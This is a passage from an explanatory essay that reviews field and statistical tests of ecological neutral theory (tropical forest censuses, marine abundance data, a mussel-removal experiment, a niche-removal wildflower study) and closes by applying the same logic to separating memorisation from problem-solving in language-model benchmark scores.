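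The real data passed the test in every census at Barro Colorado, and also at Pasoh and at Lambir in Malaysian Borneo. How much this result counts as evidence depends on the rival model. A neutral forest would pass about 95 percent of the time, and a forest with strong competition and a log-series pool would pass 98 to 100 percent. Passing therefore gives no reason to prefer drift over this kind of competition. A forest with fitness differences and an even pool would almost never pass, so the same result is strong evidence against that combination. Saying only that the data are "consistent with neutrality" hides the difference between these two cases.

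The test can reject the neutral model for a real forest, as it did for both censuses at Yasuni in Ecuador, with *p*-values of 0.001 and 0.014. Al Hammal and colleagues could not estimate how large a plot at Barro Colorado would have to be to reveal competition. Their calculations became too slow beyond about 30,000 trees, and they found no rule for extrapolating from smaller communities.

### Predicting the next hectare

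A flexible curve can fit one set of counts closely and still be wrong, so predicting counts that were not used in the fitting is a harder test. In *What's really happening on the Barro Colorado Island 50 ha forest plot?* (2025), Alroy applied this test to all 244,003 stems and 303 species in the 1990 census. Alroy divided the plot into one-hectare squares, fitted four models to each square and calculated how probable the counts in adjacent squares were under each fitted model. This gave 172 comparisons.

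The four rival models were the neutral model, the log-series, the Poisson lognormal (a lognormal community as it appears in a random sample) and a new model by Alroy. In Alroy's model, each tree has its own risk of dying, but new trees of each species arrive at a rate that does not depend on how many are already there. This might happen if most seeds blow in from outside. The rates vary randomly between species, so the model is not neutral.

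Alroy counted a model as strongly supported over a rival if it made the neighbouring counts at least ten times as probable. In 45 of the 172 comparisons, one model beat all three others by that margin. The new model did so 38 times, the Poisson lognormal 7 times and the neutral model never. The new model was strongly supported over the neutral model in 141 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. The 172 comparisons are not independent, because each square appears in several of them, both as a source of predictions and as a target.

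The result is less informative about the old dispute over whether neutral or lognormal curves fit better. By the median score, the lognormal made the neighbouring counts only about 7 percent more probable than the neutral model did, and the log-series did slightly better than either. For the whole plot, the lognormal is clearly closer to the counts than the neutral curve, although it usually predicts too many stems for the most common species.

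The neutral model that Alroy tested also fits worse than it should. Its curve for the whole plot coincides with the log-series, which predicts about 34 species with a single stem, twice the observed 17. Slow immigration reduces the number of such species, so a neutral model with an adjustable local immigration rate, *m*, should have moved away from the log-series and fitted better. Alroy's fitting function, fitmzsm from the software package sads, probably describes the metacommunity and has no *m*. If so, the 141 defeats are evidence against a neutral forest with unrestricted immigration, but not against the version that Hubbell and Volkov and colleagues had fitted, with an *m* of about 0.1.

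Alroy concludes that the data firmly reject neutral theory. Ryan Chisholm, who had proved with Pacala that niche and neutral models can produce the same curve, takes a different view in a 2024 review of the theory's history on the island. Alroy reports that Chisholm still favours the neutral model for these trees and calls the debate over the lognormal a "dead end". Chisholm also accepts that the theory needs extra mechanisms to match how forests really change. Alroy complains that a theory open to any such addition cannot be tested. Two decades of reversals support Chisholm on the narrower question of whether neutral and lognormal curves can be separated on this plot. But Alroy's method improves on the earlier fits, and somebody could repeat it with the local neutral model.

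### Coral reefs and other marine communities

A forest gives only one species-abundance curve, however many stems it has, but reefs offer many separate communities, so small discrepancies that mean little at one site can add up. If the counts at each of 50 independent sites are 1.2 times as probable under the lognormal as under the neutral model, all the counts together are about 9,000 times as probable under the lognormal.

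In 2006 Maria Dornelas, Sean Connolly and Terence Hughes published *Coral reef diversity refutes the neutral theory of biodiversity*. They compared the species composition of Indo-Pacific reefs and found that the reefs were less similar to each other than Hubbell's model allowed, and that the degree of similarity varied more. Volkov, Hubbell and two colleagues answered in 2007 with a different neutral model, which they reported fitted the abundance curves of both reefs and rainforests. Every species still had the same prospects in this model, but species fluctuated independently, so the total number of individuals was no longer fixed.

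Connolly and colleagues tested that reply in 2009 on corals and fishes from sites along 10,000 kilometres of the Pacific. They fitted the zero-sum multinomial, the Poisson lognormal and the negative binomial, which the 2007 model predicts. For corals, the lognormal's log-likelihood was 224 units above the zero-sum multinomial's and 197 above the negative binomial's. For fishes, the leads were 48 and 43. A lead of 2.3 units means that the data are ten times as probable under one model as under the other. Neither neutral curve could produce many very rare species and a few extremely common ones at once.

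For the fishes, however, a separate goodness-of-fit test rejected none of the three models. A researcher who fitted only the neutral model could therefore have reported a good fit, even though the lognormal fitted the same data clearly better.

A defender of neutrality could still propose another neutral model. Connolly, MacNeil and colleagues (2014), in *Commonness and rarity in the marine biosphere*, tried to address all such proposals at once. They found that a gamma distribution approximated the abundances in five neutral models with different assumptions about how new species arise, how individuals are spread out in space and whether species affect each other's numbers. In simulated neutral communities, the gamma fitted better than the lognormal, and its advantage grew as the data became more informative. The comparison would therefore favour neutrality if neutrality were true.

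They then fitted both curves to 1,185 abundance distributions from 14 marine ecosystems, from the shore to the deep sea and from the tropics to Antarctica. The lognormal fitted better, and its advantage grew with more informative data. When they added together the evidence from individual sites, it had more than 99 percent of the support in every ecosystem. When they merged the counts for each whole region, it fitted better in 13 of the 14, all except invertebrates in eastern Bass Strait, off Australia. The lognormal also fitted well in absolute terms. A test at the 5 percent level rejected it at 4.8 percent of sites, about what chance would produce if it were correct.

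The neutral approximation failed mainly because of the most common species. The dominance of the top species explained more than half of the variation in how strongly the data favoured the lognormal, while the share of rare species explained little. Clumping could account for part of this, because the fits assume that individuals enter the sample independently. A net that catches a whole school of fish will make one species look dominant even if all species have equal prospects. Connolly and colleagues had suggested in 2009 that clumping might explain the lognormal's small misfit on corals. It's harder to see how clumping would produce the same discrepancy in fishes, molluscs, crustaceans and plankton, or why the discrepancy would persist after researchers merged many samples.

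### From a failed neutral model to niches

Every neutral model makes assumptions besides equal chances. Hubbell's, for example, also fixes the size of the local community and specifies how new species arise. Etienne (2007) separates the assumption about speciation from neutrality, so a bad fit may be due to the speciation assumption rather than neutrality. The 2014 marine study is the strongest of these tests because it covered five neutral models and its result does not depend on one choice of such assumptions, although a sixth model might still behave differently.

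If equal chances is the assumption that failed, species must differ in some way that affects their numbers, but these need not be the niche differences that would let them coexist. Connolly and colleagues say that their lognormal fits cannot identify which differences are responsible. The curve could come from niches that vary along many dimensions, different responses to good and bad years, or trade-offs between growth and survival. In Alroy's winning model, species recruit and die at different rates, and there is no competition between particular species.

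The marine evidence points at least as much to differences in fitness as to niche differences. A species can dominate a reef because it uses a resource that no other species uses, or because it uses shared resources better than the others do. Either advantage would make it too common for a neutral model to explain. But the second tends to drive other species out, so ecologists would still need niche differences, or some other process, to explain why those species persist.

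## Repeated censuses and maps of the same forest

The abundance fits for Barro Colorado Island use each census separately. They leave out what happened to each species between censuses and where its trees stand, although field crews recorded both by recounting the plot about every five years and mapping every stem. Drift also implies predictions about these data, and some are much easier to test than the shape of the abundance curve.

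### How fast drift can change a population

Suppose a species has *N* trees, and each tree survives and reproduces independently of the others. Over a few years, one tree dies, another leaves two surviving offspring, and most do neither. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the population's total change is *N* times the variance for a single tree. The typical change is proportional to √*N*, so if one species has 100 times as many trees as another, its typical change is only 10 times as large.

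Environmental luck, such as a drought, affects all the trees of a species together, so it changes small and large populations by the same percentage. The typical change is then proportional to *N*, and its variance to *N*². With both kinds of luck at work,

variance of the change = *σ*ᵈ² · *N* + *σ*ᵉ² · *N*²

where *σ*ᵈ² is the variance due to one tree's own luck and *σ*ᵉ² is the variance of the growth rate that all trees of the species share. If *σ*ᵈ is 1 and *σ*ᵉ is 0.1, the two terms are equal at 100 trees, but at 10,000 trees the environmental term is 100 times as large. Common species therefore provide the clearest test, whereas the rival abundance curves differ most for the rarest.

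Kalyuzhny, Schreiber and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal fluctuation scaling in populations and communities*, divide each change in population by the square root of the starting population. Under drift alone, the variance of this normalised change is the same for small and large populations. Environmental luck makes it rise with population size. This rise is better evidence of environmental luck than the size of the changes, because drift can also cause large changes if a few trees produce most of the offspring. In their model, some trees are active between censuses, and each active tree either dies or reproduces. If half the trees are active and only a fifth of those reproduce, the variance per tree is five times what it would be if every active tree could reproduce. But it is the same for every tree, so the total variance still grows in proportion to *N*.

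They also warn that counting errors can produce either pattern. Missing individual trees at random adds variance proportional to *N*, and missing whole clumps adds variance proportional to *N*². Over long periods, any force that holds a population near an equilibrium also changes the relationship. Accurate counts a few years apart reduce both problems, and the Barro Colorado censuses nearly meet these conditions.

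### Swings in twelve forests

The most common species on the plot fell from about 40,000 stems to 30,000 in roughly half a generation. Danino, Shnerb and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of environmental stochasticity on species richness in neutral communities*, note that drift would typically change that number by about 200 in a whole generation. Very unequal reproduction can't plausibly explain the larger drop, because in the model with active trees, drift would typically produce a change of 10,000 only if about four trees were the parents of all 20,000 or so recruits.

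Chisholm, Fung and colleagues report in *Assessing the spatial scale of synchrony in forest tree population dynamics* that common species, those with more than 1,000 individuals on the Barro Colorado plot, changed in abundance by an average of 28 percent between 1982 and 2010, more than ten times what drift predicts. Ryan Chisholm had earlier found the same discrepancy in census data on more than 4,000 tree species in 12 forests around the world. Quanta Magazine's *A Timely Fix for a Grand Theory of Nature* quotes him calling the fluctuations "orders of magnitude bigger" than neutral theory would predict. At Barro Colorado, the population of *Inga marginata*, a small tree, grew from 400 in 2005 to nearly 800 in 2010. Drift would typically change a population of 400 by about 20 in a generation.

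In their study of synchrony, Chisholm and Fung estimated correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 between a species' growth rates in different parts of the same plot, less than a kilometre apart. We wouldn't expect such strong correlations if each tree's luck were independent. The correlation weakened with distance but was still positive at 100 kilometres and beyond. Seeds typically travel less than 100 metres, so migration can't link such distant forests within a few decades. Something in the environment must affect the forests together, and Chisholm and colleagues think it is mainly climate. For example, ecologists have attributed a 50 percent decline in the canopy tree *Poulsenia armata* at Barro Colorado to drought.

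Drift is also too slow over long periods. The most common tree species in the Amazon has about a billion individuals. Danino and colleagues estimate that drift would need about a billion generations to build up such a population from a single tree. At 50 years per generation, that is more than three times the age of the universe.

### Nearly the same curve, very different changes

One way to repair Hubbell's model is to let each species have good and bad periods. Kalyuzhny, Kadmon and Shnerb (2014), in *A generalized neutral theory explains static and dynamic properties of biotic communities*, did this and compared the result with the original model, using the 21,500 or so trees at Barro Colorado with trunks at least 10 centimetres thick. Both models follow Hubbell's rules for deaths and immigration. When a local tree supplies the replacement, the probability that this tree belongs to species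 *k* in the new model is

*P*(*k*) = *N*ₖ*f*ₖ / Σ*N*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

where *N*ₖ is the species' abundance, *f*ₖ is its current fitness, and the sum runs over all species. If every fitness is the same, this is Hubbell's model. Each species draws a new fitness about every ten years, always from the same distribution as every other species. Some species do better for a while, but none has a lasting advantage.

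The ten-year figure comes from the censuses. A population that had grown between two censuses had a 0.75 probability of growing again by the next one, and shrinking populations were as likely to keep shrinking. This would be expected if a species has an even chance of drawing a new fitness in five years, and the new fitness is equally likely to continue or reverse the trend (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

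The table compares the two models. R² measures how closely each model matches the abundance distribution in the 1995 census, where 1 is a perfect match. P is the probability that a forest that followed the model would differ from the predicted distribution of population changes at least as much as the real forest did.

| Test | Original neutral model | Model with fluctuating fitness |
|---|---|---|
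| Abundance distribution, R² | 0.9301 | 0.9265 |
| Changes over 5 years, P | below 0.0001 | 0.177 |
| Changes over 20 years, P | below 0.0001 | 0.09 |

The original model fits the abundance curve very slightly better than the new one, but the difference is too small to choose between them. The population changes decisively rule out the original model. The normalised variance also rose with population size, as expected if environmental luck affects populations. The new model's predictions covered the observed values except in the smallest populations, which varied more than either model predicted.

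The new model had an advantage, because Kalyuzhny and colleagues fitted its extra parameter, for how widely fitness varies, to the same population changes that they then used for the test. Its P of 0.09 is also not far from rejection. But they did not fit the parameter to the abundance curve, which the new model matches almost as well as the original does, though the fit could easily have become worse. They also did not fit it to the rate at which the plot's species composition diverged from that of 1985, which the new model predicted much better than the original did. The case against the original model also does not depend on how well the new one fits.

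A second group reached the same result with a different model. Quanta Magazine reports that Tak Fung, Chisholm and others simulated one forest in Panama and one in Malaysia, with and without environmental luck. Both versions matched the mix of common and rare species, but only the version with environmental luck approximated the changes over nearly 30 years. Hubbell accepted the finding but objected that it does not identify the source of the variation, for which he saw "a gazillion and one" candidates.

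The time between counts affects what such a comparison can reveal. Brigatti (2026), in *Growth-rate distributions at stationarity*, analyses two models that produce the same abundance distribution, one dominated by drift and one by environmental noise. If enough time passes between two counts, the second no longer depends on the first. The growth rates between them then add no information to the abundance distribution and are distributed identically in both models. The models' growth rates differ only over shorter intervals. For trees that take about 50 years to replace themselves, intervals of 5 and 20 years are short enough to show this difference.

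### Equal in the long run

The model that survived these tests still gives every species the same average fitness, but it is not purely a model of chance, because species respond differently to the same conditions. Under some circumstances these differences protect rare species, which ecologists call the storage effect. Danino and colleagues illustrate it with a forest of 100 trees, 20 of species A and 80 of species B. Each year a fifth of the trees die at random, leaving 16 of A and 64 of B, and whichever species has the better year fills all 20 gaps. A is equally likely to rise to 36 or fall to 16, so it gains six trees on average only because it is rare.

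The advantage reverses if the weather determines which trees die instead of which seedlings succeed. Suppose the species with the worse year suffers all 20 deaths, and the surviving trees then fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. In a bad year A disappears, and in a good year it rises only to 25, so on average it loses more than seven trees. In Kalyuzhny and colleagues' model, the environment affects only recruitment, which is the favourable case. They cite an earlier analysis that found a significant storage effect at Barro Colorado, but their own comparison is weak evidence for one, because over 5 or 20 years random swings largely hide any slow return toward an equilibrium.

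Large swings can also remove species by shrinking their populations until they die out. Fung, Chisholm and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal population variability in local forest communities has mixed effects*, fitted a model with both effects to 21 forest plots containing about 3 million trees. The fluctuations usually made it harder for species to coexist, although in some plots they helped or made little difference. Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2025), in *Fluctuating growth rates link turnover and unevenness in species-rich communities*, used a model without the storage effect. Even when species had equal average fitness, the fluctuations drove the community toward dominance by one species unless dispersal or self-limitation counteracted them. The censuses therefore rule out pure drift, but they don't show that stable niches keep the species together.

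### Trees on a map

The positions of trees provide a different test of neutrality, because species with different needs should tend to grow in different places. But even interchangeable species form clumps under drift, because most seeds land near their parents, and two such species can overlap or grow apart by chance. A map is evidence against neutrality only if it differs from what births, deaths and short-range dispersal would produce.

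Zgaga, Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest*, made this comparison with eight censuses of Barro Colorado from 1982 to 2015. They divided the plot into squares. In each square, they counted the stems of each of the 100 most abundant species. They calculated the correlation across squares between the counts of every pair of species, and repeated this with squares of different sizes, starting at 5 metres a side.

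A table of 100 species contains 4,950 correlations, many of them due to sampling noise. Zgaga and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that many species share, such as one group being common in the same squares where another group is scarce. The eigenvalues of the correlation table measure how much of the variation follows each such pattern. For *S* unrelated species counted in *T* squares, random-matrix theory says that noise should rarely produce an eigenvalue above

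(1 + √(*S*/*T*))²

With 100 species and 1,250 squares of 20 by 20 metres, the limit is 1.65. Eight patterns exceeded it and together accounted for 25 percent of the variation.

The neutral comparison was a simulated forest on a grid of 500 by 500 sites, each holding one tree. When a randomly chosen tree dies, the offspring of a nearby tree usually replaces it, and occasionally a new species does. Zgaga and colleagues ran 100 such forests through the same analysis. With small squares, the simulated forests had many more patterns above the noise limit than the real one. The numbers converged as the squares got larger. From 29 metres up to 45 metres, the largest size they could test, the real forest's count stayed within two standard deviations of the neutral average. They place the crossover at 25 to 30 metres.

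The number of patterns in the real forest fell only from about ten at 5 metres to seven at 45 metres, so the convergence came almost entirely from the neutral model losing patterns as the squares grew. The size at which that happens presumably depends on how far seeds travel in the simulation. Zgaga and colleagues accept that their comparison depends on how they calibrated the model. Even above the crossover, the two or three strongest patterns in the real forest were stronger than those in the neutral model, and they strengthened as the squares grew.

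A second statistic, which doesn't involve squares, is the probability that two stems a given distance apart belong to the same species. In a neutral forest this probability should fall in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. In each census it did so from 25 to 500 metres, but pairs 5 metres apart were 15 to 21 percent more likely to match than the logarithmic rule predicts. Removing the 20 most abundant species made the excess larger, so a few very common species were not responsible for it. The eight censuses mostly recount the same trees, so their agreement adds little evidence. Comparing saplings with large trees is a better check because they are different individuals. Both groups showed an excess of about 20 percent at 5 metres and returned to the rule by about 25 metres.

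A neutral model fitted to the long-distance part of this curve had fewer matching pairs at short distances than the real forest. In that model, offspring land with equal probability anywhere in a square reaching about 20 metres from the parent. Real seeds are more concentrated near the tree, which could explain some of the forest's excess without any difference between species. The model used for the correlation test had a much shorter dispersal distance of three grid sites. The crossover falls in the same range for both statistics, but no single neutral model had to match both.

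To look for the causes of the small-scale patterns, Zgaga and colleagues used soil maps with a resolution of 20 metres. They predicted each species' count in a square from nutrients such as phosphorus and nitrate, subtracted the prediction, and recalculated the correlations from what was left. *Tetragastris panamensis* and *X. macrantha* often grow together, but most of their association disappeared, which suggests that they favour the same soils. *Inga marginata* and *C. lasiocalyx* tend to grow apart because they favour different soils. For another pair, the association became stronger because their soil preferences had been separating them while something else kept them together.

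The soil results are the most direct evidence here of lasting differences between species, though only of differences in where they grow. The correlations that remain after the subtraction are harder to interpret. The largest, 0.376, is between a tall canopy tree and an understorey shrub. The shrub prefers indirect light, so it may benefit from the tree's shade, but both species may just as well be responding to something the soil maps leave out. Zgaga and colleagues treat such pairs as hypotheses about interactions that other evidence, such as experiments, would have to confirm.

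### Neutral for one purpose and not for another

The 25-to-30-metre crossover applies to the number of shared patterns among the 100 most common species. Zgaga and colleagues caution that other properties of the forest may remain non-neutral at larger scales. For example, which species grow together still depends on habitat at scales well above 30 metres. They also note that they did not examine rare species or changes over time. They cite May, Huth and Wiegand, who tested a spatial neutral model on six patterns from the same plot, as evidence that such models can match several patterns individually but not all at once.

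Zgaga and colleagues explain the crossover by arguing that a large enough square averages over the neighbourhood in which a tree competes and drops its seeds. A species that gains in one spot and loses in another then looks as if it had no advantage anywhere. If they are right, the crossover should occur at a greater distance in forests where seeds travel farther, and they suggest testing this on other large plots.

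Averaging over space does not remove the swings over time, because a species tends to do well or badly across the whole plot at once. If a species' growth rate varies equally and independently in each of 100 equal areas, the growth rate of the total varies only a tenth as much as that of one area. With a correlation of 0.7 between areas, in the middle of the range that Chisholm and colleagues estimated, it still varies 84 percent as much. So the fall from 40,000 stems to 30,000 is plain in a count of all 50 hectares, far above the scale at which the map begins to look neutral. Drift adequately describes how many species are common or rare in one census of the whole plot, but its description of how much their numbers change by the next census is false.

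## Removing species and removing niche differences

Ecologists have to change a community to find out whether differences between its species let them coexist. Timothy Wootton did this on a rocky shore by removing the dominant species. Jonathan Levine and Janneke HilleRisLambers cancelled the effect of niche differences among wildflowers without removing any species.

### A shore without its mussels

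On Tatoosh Island, off the coast of Washington State, the California mussel covers much of the rock in the middle of the tidal zone. Algae and other animals live in crevices between the mussels or in gaps left when large waves tear mussels away, as Wootton and Forester describe in *Complex Population Dynamics in Mussels Arising from Density-Linked Stochasticity* (2013).

Wootton published his test in 2005 as *Field parameterization and experimental test of the neutral theory of biodiversity*. Fitting abundance distributions is a relatively weak test because it involves tuning two critical parameters, according to the abstract of the US National Science Foundation award that funded the wider project. Wootton instead estimated the model's parameters from records of how organisms replace one another on the rock, then used the model to predict the results of an experiment that he had not used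 in the estimates.

The records come from fixed points, whose occupants Wootton identified once or twice a year from 1993 (Wootton, 2022, *A long-term series of species occupying fixed points on the middle intertidal*). Some points are the crossings of a 10-by-10 grid of lines in a frame 65 centimetres square. Others lie along transects 9.1 metres long, with 30 points each. A change from a mussel one year to a barnacle the next counts as one replacement. The series was a little over a decade old when Wootton published the test. In other plots, he selectively removed the mussels to simulate their local extinction and compared these plots with the untouched ones.

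The neutral model matched the abundance distribution of the undisturbed shore, but it predicted the results of the removal poorly. A removal is a much more demanding test, as a made-up example shows. Suppose mussels occupy 70 of 100 points, species A, B and C occupy 15, 10 and 5, and the mussels are removed. In a neutral model, the offspring of randomly chosen survivors fill the empty points, so A, B and C should end up with about 50, 33 and 17. Drift will scatter these numbers, and immigration will pull them toward the regional proportions. But the model would predict the same for A, B and C if any other species had occupied the 70 points. If C is an alga that quickly colonises bare rock, or one that mussels used to smother, it may take most of the space, and a neutral model cannot represent that.

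An earlier result makes it unlikely that the effects of a removal are simply unpredictable from data on an undisturbed shore, which would also explain a bad prediction. In 2004 Wootton used a Markov chain model, which is a table of the probabilities that a point held by one species will be held by each of the others at the next count. He estimated these probabilities without using the experimental plots, and the model accurately predicted what happened after he removed two mussel species. It has many more parameters than a neutral model, but he could not have tuned them to the removal. Unlike the neutral model, it distinguishes between species.

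Removing mussels also does more than remove a competitor. On the coast of Patagonia, *Whole-Community Facilitation Regulates Biodiversity on Patagonian Rocky Shores* reports an average of 28.9 species per site within mussel beds and only 2.7 on rock without mussels, so a mussel bed is a habitat as well as a rival for space. This side effect limits what Wootton's result can say about competition. It doesn't rescue neutrality, because a species that shelters others is not interchangeable with one that doesn't. Damage from the removal work itself would be a more serious problem, but a model estimated from untouched rock would then probably have failed too. (Interventions inside AI models can have unintended effects of the same kind.)

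Some ecologists think exact neutrality was never plausible. *Different but equal* (Purves and Turnbull, 2010) argues that species with such different traits could have equal fitness only if every advantage were exactly offset by a disadvantage, which it considers extremely unlikely. On that view, any sufficiently powerful test will reject neutral theory. Defenders can reply that the theory is an approximation, but *The case for ecological neutral theory* (Rosindell, Hubbell and colleagues, 2012) accepts that it can't be both an approximation and a null hypothesis at the same time. At Tatoosh, the theory approximated the abundance distribution well but was a poor guide to what happened when the mussels were lost.

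Like the reef counts, the removal does not show whether the dominant species owes its position to niche differences or to higher fitness.

### Growth when rare

In *A niche for neutrality*, Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007) propose testing for niche differences by checking whether a species grows faster per individual when it is rare. A species that limits itself more than it limits others faces less competition when it is rare, so each individual leaves more offspring. This advantage disappears as the species becomes common. If species limit one another exactly as much as they limit themselves, growth per individual does not depend on how common a species is. A fitness difference without niche differences changes a species' growth per individual by the same amount whether it is rare or common.

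Their example is a pair of annual plants. Without competition, a plant of species 1 would leave *s*₁ offspring and a plant of species 2 would leave *s*₂. Let *e* be the effect of a plant on the other species divided by its effect on its own. When species 1 is very rare and species 2 has filled the site, the population of species 1 is multiplied each year by

*s*₁ / (1 + *e*(*s*₂ − 1))

If *e* is 1, there are no niche differences and the formula reduces to *s*₁/*s*₂. The two species coexist stably only if the formula gives a value above 1 for each species when it is rare. The table applies the formula to settings that Adler and colleagues chose.

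| Setting | *s*₁ and *s*₂ | *e* | Species 1 when rare | Species 2 when rare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 and 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Drift decides |
| Equal fitness, slight niche differences | 10 and 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Both persist |
| Unequal fitness, no niche differences | 7.2 and 12.8 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.78 | Species 2 wins |
| Unequal fitness, large niche differences | 8.1 and 11.9 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 2.43 | Both persist |
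| More unequal fitness, same niche differences | 7.2 and 12.8 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 2.90 | Species 2 wins |

Species with nearly equal fitness can coexist with only slight niche differences, but when their fitness is less equal, even large niche differences may not be enough. Adler and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to ask whether niches or neutrality govern a community. They want ecologists to measure both niche and fitness differences to find out whether strong niche differences are overcoming large fitness differences, or weak ones are acting on species that are already well matched.

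Measuring a species' growth when it is rare can separate explanations that the abundance distribution can't, because the distribution gives each species' share at only one moment. A species with 5 percent of the trees might be drifting through that value, or it might return there whenever something pushes it away. It falls in the same abundance class either way. Changing its share to 1 percent or 20 percent and measuring its growth again would distinguish the two. Adjusting Hubbell's diversity number *θ* couldn't explain a tendency to return, because no value of it makes local trees reproduce faster when their species is rare.

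However, immigration can produce the same effect. Suppose a neutral forest has 1,000 trees, 1 percent of recruits are immigrants, and a species makes up 5 percent of the regional pool they come from. If the species has 10 trees, then over 1,000 deaths it loses about 10 and gains 10.4, which is growth of 4 percent. If it has 200 trees, it shrinks by about 0.75 percent. The species seems to benefit from being rare even though every tree has the same chances. A fair test has to leave immigrants out of the count or control the supply of seeds.

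It also has to compare a species' growth when it is rare with the same species' growth when it is common. Rare species may be rare because they are poor competitors, so comparing them with common species would confuse fitness differences with niche differences. Adler and colleagues warn that a species' share of the community seldom varies much in nature, which is a reason to set it by experiment.

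### Ten wildflowers

In *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009) studied ten annual plant species that grow on serpentine, a harsh soil, in Santa Barbara County, California. The species look much alike but differ in root depth and in when they shed their seeds. Roots reach down about 50 centimetres in the grass *Vulpia microstachys* and 169 centimetres in the sage *Salvia columbariae*. One species has shed half its seeds by mid-April, and another not until late August.

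Levine and HilleRisLambers could not make the plants alike, so they removed the effect of the plants' niche differences on the next generation. In their model, a seed can survive in the soil without germinating, or it can germinate and grow into a plant that produces fewer seeds when its neighbours are more crowded. The size of this reduction normally depends on the neighbours' species. To cancel the niche differences, they required each species to limit its competitors exactly as much as itself. Crowding then reduces every species' seed output by the same factor, so differences in growth between species depend only on germination, seed survival and the number of seeds a plant produces when uncrowded.

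Both treatments began with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided equally by weight among the ten species. In the control plots, Levine and HilleRisLambers harvested all the seeds, added an estimate of those surviving in the soil, scaled the mixture back to 15 grams and sowed it in a new plot. In the niche-removal plots, they measured the plants' vital rates, calculated how fast each species' population would have grown without niche differences, and sowed the next plot in the resulting proportions. They repeated this for two generations, with ten plots in each treatment.

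The calculated growth rates differed between species by several orders of magnitude. After two generations, the Shannon index was 0.67 lower in the niche-removal plots than in the controls, a drop of a third. The control plots were about as diverse as a community of seven equally common species, and the niche-removal plots about as diverse as a community of four. When Levine and HilleRisLambers projected the effects of the removal further ahead, *Salvia* made up 99.9 percent of the community within 15 years. A different calculation for the same removal gave 29 years, still far too fast for species that supposedly coexist because they are well matched.

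Drift could not plausibly explain the gap. Levine and HilleRisLambers simulated ten identical species 100,000 times, with plots of the real size and realistic variation in how many seeds individual plants produce. The probability of a difference as large as 0.67 was below 1 in 10,000. In the control plots, niche differences slowed the most successful species but didn't make the species equal. Diversity there had also fallen further than drift could explain, so those communities weren't neutral either.

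The weak point of this comparison is the formula used to choose seeds for the niche-removal plots, because if the formula is wrong, the treatment is too. According to Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*, Levine estimated that about 10 percent of colleagues didn't believe the result, and acknowledged that removing all niche differences with a mathematical model seemed "a little bit too good to be true". Levine and HilleRisLambers had compared their model with seven alternatives and found that it best described how seed production falls with crowding.

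A separate experiment supports the result without relying on the formula. Levine and HilleRisLambers varied each species' share of the sown mixture and measured its growth directly. Growth rates rose when species became rare, which is expected under niche differences but not under neutrality. The strength of the effect varied, and an early report on this community, *Niche and neutral controls over the coexistence of serpentine annual plants* (Levine and Hille Ris Lambers, 2007), found very weak stabilization for some of the species, which were sown at between 1 and 100 percent of the mixture.

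Together, the two experiments show that niche differences are a cause of coexistence in these plots, but not which differences are responsible. Rooting depth, season and natural enemies are likely candidates. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to remove one difference at a time.

### From wildflowers to forests

Half-square-metre plots of annual plants are very different from a rainforest. Levine told Pacific Standard that he chose annuals because their simple lives make it possible to build believable models of them, and that he hoped the answer would apply broadly. Small plots and two seasons may even understate niche differences, because they leave out most of the variation in soil and weather that different species could exploit. But trees may still differ from annuals in how closely matched they are, and more experiments on annuals can't settle whether they do.

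The approach extends to longer-lived plants, at least in a model. In *Coexistence of perennial plants*, Ellner, Adler and Levine (2010) removed niche differences from a model of sagebrush steppe that they had built from field data. With the niche differences in place, every species could grow when rare. Ellner et al. concluded that diversity cannot be understood without the niche differences that neutral theory leaves out.

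For tropical forests, the evidence on self-limitation comes mostly from observation. Adler and colleagues cite studies in which tropical and temperate trees limited the establishment and survival of their own species more than other species did. They caution that an effect at one stage of life may be offset at another. Seed movement can also bias such estimates. For example, one square of forest might have 10 adults of a species and a neighbouring square 2. If every adult produces 10 seedlings and half of them come up in the other square, each square has 60 seedlings. That is 6 per adult in the crowded square and 30 per adult in the sparse one. An ecologist who ignored seed movement would wrongly infer severe self-limitation from this difference.

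Ecologists can reduce this bias by modelling where seeds land, or avoid it by sowing known numbers of seeds, as in the wildflower experiments. The niche-removal calculation does not depend on the strength of self-limitation, so an inflated estimate of that strength could not have produced the fall in diversity.

The answer may be different in other communities. *Unveiling the transition from niche to dispersal assembly in ecology* (2023) describes an experiment on tropical seawalls in which researchers varied immigration instead of growth. They enclosed identical concrete tiles in cages with different numbers of 40-millimetre holes for organisms to enter through, creating 12 levels of immigration. With little immigration, the number of species levelled off at a low value, which suggests that the tiles offered few niches. The number kept rising with more immigration, so most species on the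 tiles with high immigration were there because new arrivals kept replacing those that died out.

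## The same benchmark score from recall or from problem-solving

Levine and HilleRisLambers tested whether niche differences let their wildflowers coexist by removing the effect of those differences. Evaluators who suspect that a language model has memorised a test can do something similar by changing the questions. Memorised answers don't help with new questions, so any part of the score that came from memorisation should disappear.

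A model may answer a question correctly because the question and its answer were in its training data. It may also rely on a surface cue, for example by choosing the longest option in a multiple-choice test where the correct option tends to be the longest. Or it may follow a procedure that works on new questions, such as turning a word problem into a sum and working it out. Accuracy combines all three, because a correct answer earns one point however the model reached it.

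### Eighty percent in more than one way

Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of a test's questions and solves a share *s* of the rest. Then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

| Share memorised (*m*) | Success on the rest (*s*) | Score on the old test | Score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |

A single score can't determine both *m*, the share of questions answered from recall, and *s*, the success rate on the rest, and a longer test of the same kind wouldn't help. The score on new questions of equal difficulty gives *s* directly, and *m* then equals (score − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

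The drop from old to fresh questions is *m*(1 − *s*), which is small for a strong model even if it has memorised many of the answers. With *m* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.95, the score falls only from 97.5 to 95 percent. A small drop therefore means the score will hold up on similar questions, but the model may still have memorised many of the answers. *m* is also hard to estimate for strong models. If a model with no memorised answers scores 95 percent on the old questions and 93 percent on fresh ones that happen to be slightly harder, the formula gives an *m* of 0.29.

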